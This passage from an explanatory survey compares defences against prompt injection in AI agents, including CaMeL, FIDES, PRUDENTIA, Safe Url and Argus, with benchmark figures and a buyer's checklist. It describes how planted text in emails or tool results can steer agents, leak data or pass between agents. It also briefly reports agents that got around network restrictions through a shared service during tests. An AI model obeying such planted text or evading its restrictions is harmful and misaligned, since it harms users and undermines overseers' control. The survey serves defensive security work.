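4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy written in advance. For example, a policy might let the price list go only to approved suppliers.

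CaMeL's main guarantee is that a stranger's email can't add a step to the program, such as one that forwards the contact list, because the program was complete before any model read the email. But the email can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, and it can change the extracted address, which only the policy in step 5 protects against. If the user asks for a summary, the second model can also write a false one.

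The guarantee covers one agent at a time. If an agent includes text from a stranger's email in a request to a second agent, the second agent's planning model treats that text as if it came from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any group of such agents with a source of untrusted text has this weakness for at least one request. In their tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately. None succeeded with an extended version that passes outside data between agents through a separate channel. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the tests can't measure any security benefit for that model.

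Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing the data, and only later was it clear that another step was needed. The tests ran CaMeL without data policies, and such policies would probably have blocked some legitimate actions as well.

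### FIDES: labelling what the agent has seen

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. Every piece of data carries two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data $x$ and $y$ is untrusted if either of them is, and its permitted readers are

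$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y$

so only people who may read both originals may read the result. The agent then works like this:

1. A tool returns a result with its labels.
2. If adding the result would make a trusted context untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, have a separate model without tools answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted.
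4. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to its permitted readers. A policy can require one or both of these conditions.

Meta's Rule of Two restricts what an agent can combine in a session, while FIDES restricts the agent from the moment it opens untrusted text. FIDES can also allow small exceptions. For example, if the separate model may answer only yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting, the outsider controls a single bit of information, and a policy could accept that. Costa and colleagues describe this option but left it out of the version they tested.

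With the policies on, no injection in AgentDojo succeeded. With them off, the GPT-4o version allowed 21, compared with 152 for a basic agent. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, so the result depends on correct labels. In a real mailbox, someone has to decide whether a calendar entry or a payment description is trusted, and a wrong decision removes the protection.

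The next table shows how many tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Simulated software | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables lets the agent complete many of the tasks the policies would otherwise block, except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. But a better model can't complete every blocked task, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid by design.

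FIDES also fails to prevent two kinds of harm. Planted text can still make the separate model produce an empty or false summary. An outsider who can see which tools the agent uses, or in what order, may also learn something about private data, so the guarantee is weaker than noninterference.

### PRUDENTIA and the cost of asking

These completion rates treat a blocked action as a failure, although an application could ask the user instead. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair for this reason. They compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents that, in practice, need a person to approve every consequential action. The researchers therefore measure

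$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}$

where TCR stands for task completion rate. They also count the approvals needed across all completed tasks.

The agent PRUDENTIA uses the same label checks as FIDES but gives the planning model the policies. Before opening a variable, the model must give its reason and list the tools it will use afterwards. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of outside data. If an email contains a list of ten errands, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

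Kolluri and colleagues compared the two agents on AgentDojo, using two OpenAI models:

| | o3-mini, completed with no approvals | o3-mini, approvals needed | o4-mini, completed with unlimited approvals | o4-mini, approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 | 73.2% | 19.2 |

PRUDENTIA's benefit depends on the model. With o4-mini, it nearly halved the number of approvals but completed slightly fewer tasks. With o3-mini, it completed more tasks without any approvals but reduced the number of approvals only slightly. A basic agent that asks before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals with o3-mini and completed only 24.3 percent of tasks without any.

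These counts come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that in an attack the user would notice and refuse a harmful action. They acknowledge that people who see many requests start approving them without thinking, so fewer requests may improve security as well as convenience. But endorsement is also risky, because a user who overlooks a planted errand in a list of ten marks it as trusted along with the other nine.

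### Checking the action at the exit

OpenAI's Safe Url guards against leaks through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. The agent is about to open a page or load an image automatically.
2. Safe Url looks up the exact address in an index of public web addresses. A crawler builds the index without access to any user's conversations or accounts.
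3. If the address is in the index, the agent loads it.
4. If not, the application either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning and asks for a decision.

A web address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

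The check aims to guarantee only that the agent doesn't quietly leak the user's data through the address itself, the kind of route EchoLeak used. Safe Url doesn't establish that a page is truthful or free of planted instructions. OpenAI doesn't report how often users see the warning or how many tasks fail because of it.

Exit checks can also cover programs on the user's computer. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) built one called Argus, described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* and unrelated to the *ARGUS* paper on context-dependent tasks. Argus records what the user asked for, then monitors the agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. If a request doesn't fit the task, Argus blocks it and tells the agent to find another way.

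Argus preserved at least 96.8 percent of task utility, a far smaller loss than CaMeL or FIDES had in their tests, but it blocked between 61.1 and 100 percent of attacks, depending on the model. Some of its decisions depend on judging whether an operation fits the user's request, so monitoring what leaves the agent doesn't by itself guarantee that attacks will be blocked.

### Whether the problem can be solved

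David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without privileges tricks into misusing the privileges it has. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

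OpenAI reached a similar conclusion the same month. It compared prompt injection to online scams, wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and called deterministic guarantees challenging. The company hopes constant testing and retraining will keep reducing the risk. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who doubts that such work changes the underlying problem while the limits on what agents may do remain unclear.

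Designers of restricted agents make stronger claims. CaMeL rules out new steps in the plan, FIDES rules out actions that break its policies, and Dongol's fence theorem rules out additional leaks, provided the surrounding software meets the stated assumptions. These claims are consistent with David C's position, because the guarantees hold even if the model can be manipulated. He also recommends such safeguards, and cites the original CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on them.

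The main disagreement is about how much useful work an agent can do within the restrictions. CaMeL's smaller losses with stronger models suggest that some of the lost usefulness will return as models improve. But when the user wants an agent to act on whatever an email says, someone still has to specify which actions the email may cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for limits outside the model, but describes deriving the right policies as an open problem. It also discusses agents that got around network restrictions during internal tests by communicating through a shared software service, and a proof that covers every tool call is little help if the agent can communicate outside those calls.

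The two approaches can also support each other. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* points out that when the system is strongly limited, the model has to resist manipulation only in narrow tasks, such as extracting a date from an email. Training a model for that is easier than training it to handle any request and any text safely. No published safeguard offers a comparable guarantee for a general assistant that reads everything and can act on it.

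### Questions for a claimed defence

David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A reviewer can ask its supplier:

1. **Which condition does the defence remove?** If it filters text, what limits the damage when the filter misses something?
2. **Which outcomes does it cover?** A defence against leaks may allow a false summary, a deleted file or a payment to the wrong person.
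3. **Does any step depend on a model's judgement?** If so, the supplier should give an error rate and not describe the result as a guarantee.
4. **Who decides which sources are trusted?** The answer should cover shared documents, free-text fields and saved memory.
5. **Does the protection survive a handover?** Labels can disappear when an application summarises a long session or one agent instructs another.
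6. **Can the agent act without passing through the check?** Every tool and every route out of the system counts.
7. **How hard did the testers try?** They should have known how the defence works, adapted their attacks to it, and reported the number of attempts per task.
8. **What happens to harmless text that looks suspicious?** The test should include recipes, security manuals and ordinary requests from colleagues.
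9. **How many tasks does the agent complete when nobody attacks it?** Some of them should require acting on what the agent reads.
10. **What does the user approve, and how often?** Approving one exact message gives more protection than approving a tool or endorsing a whole document.
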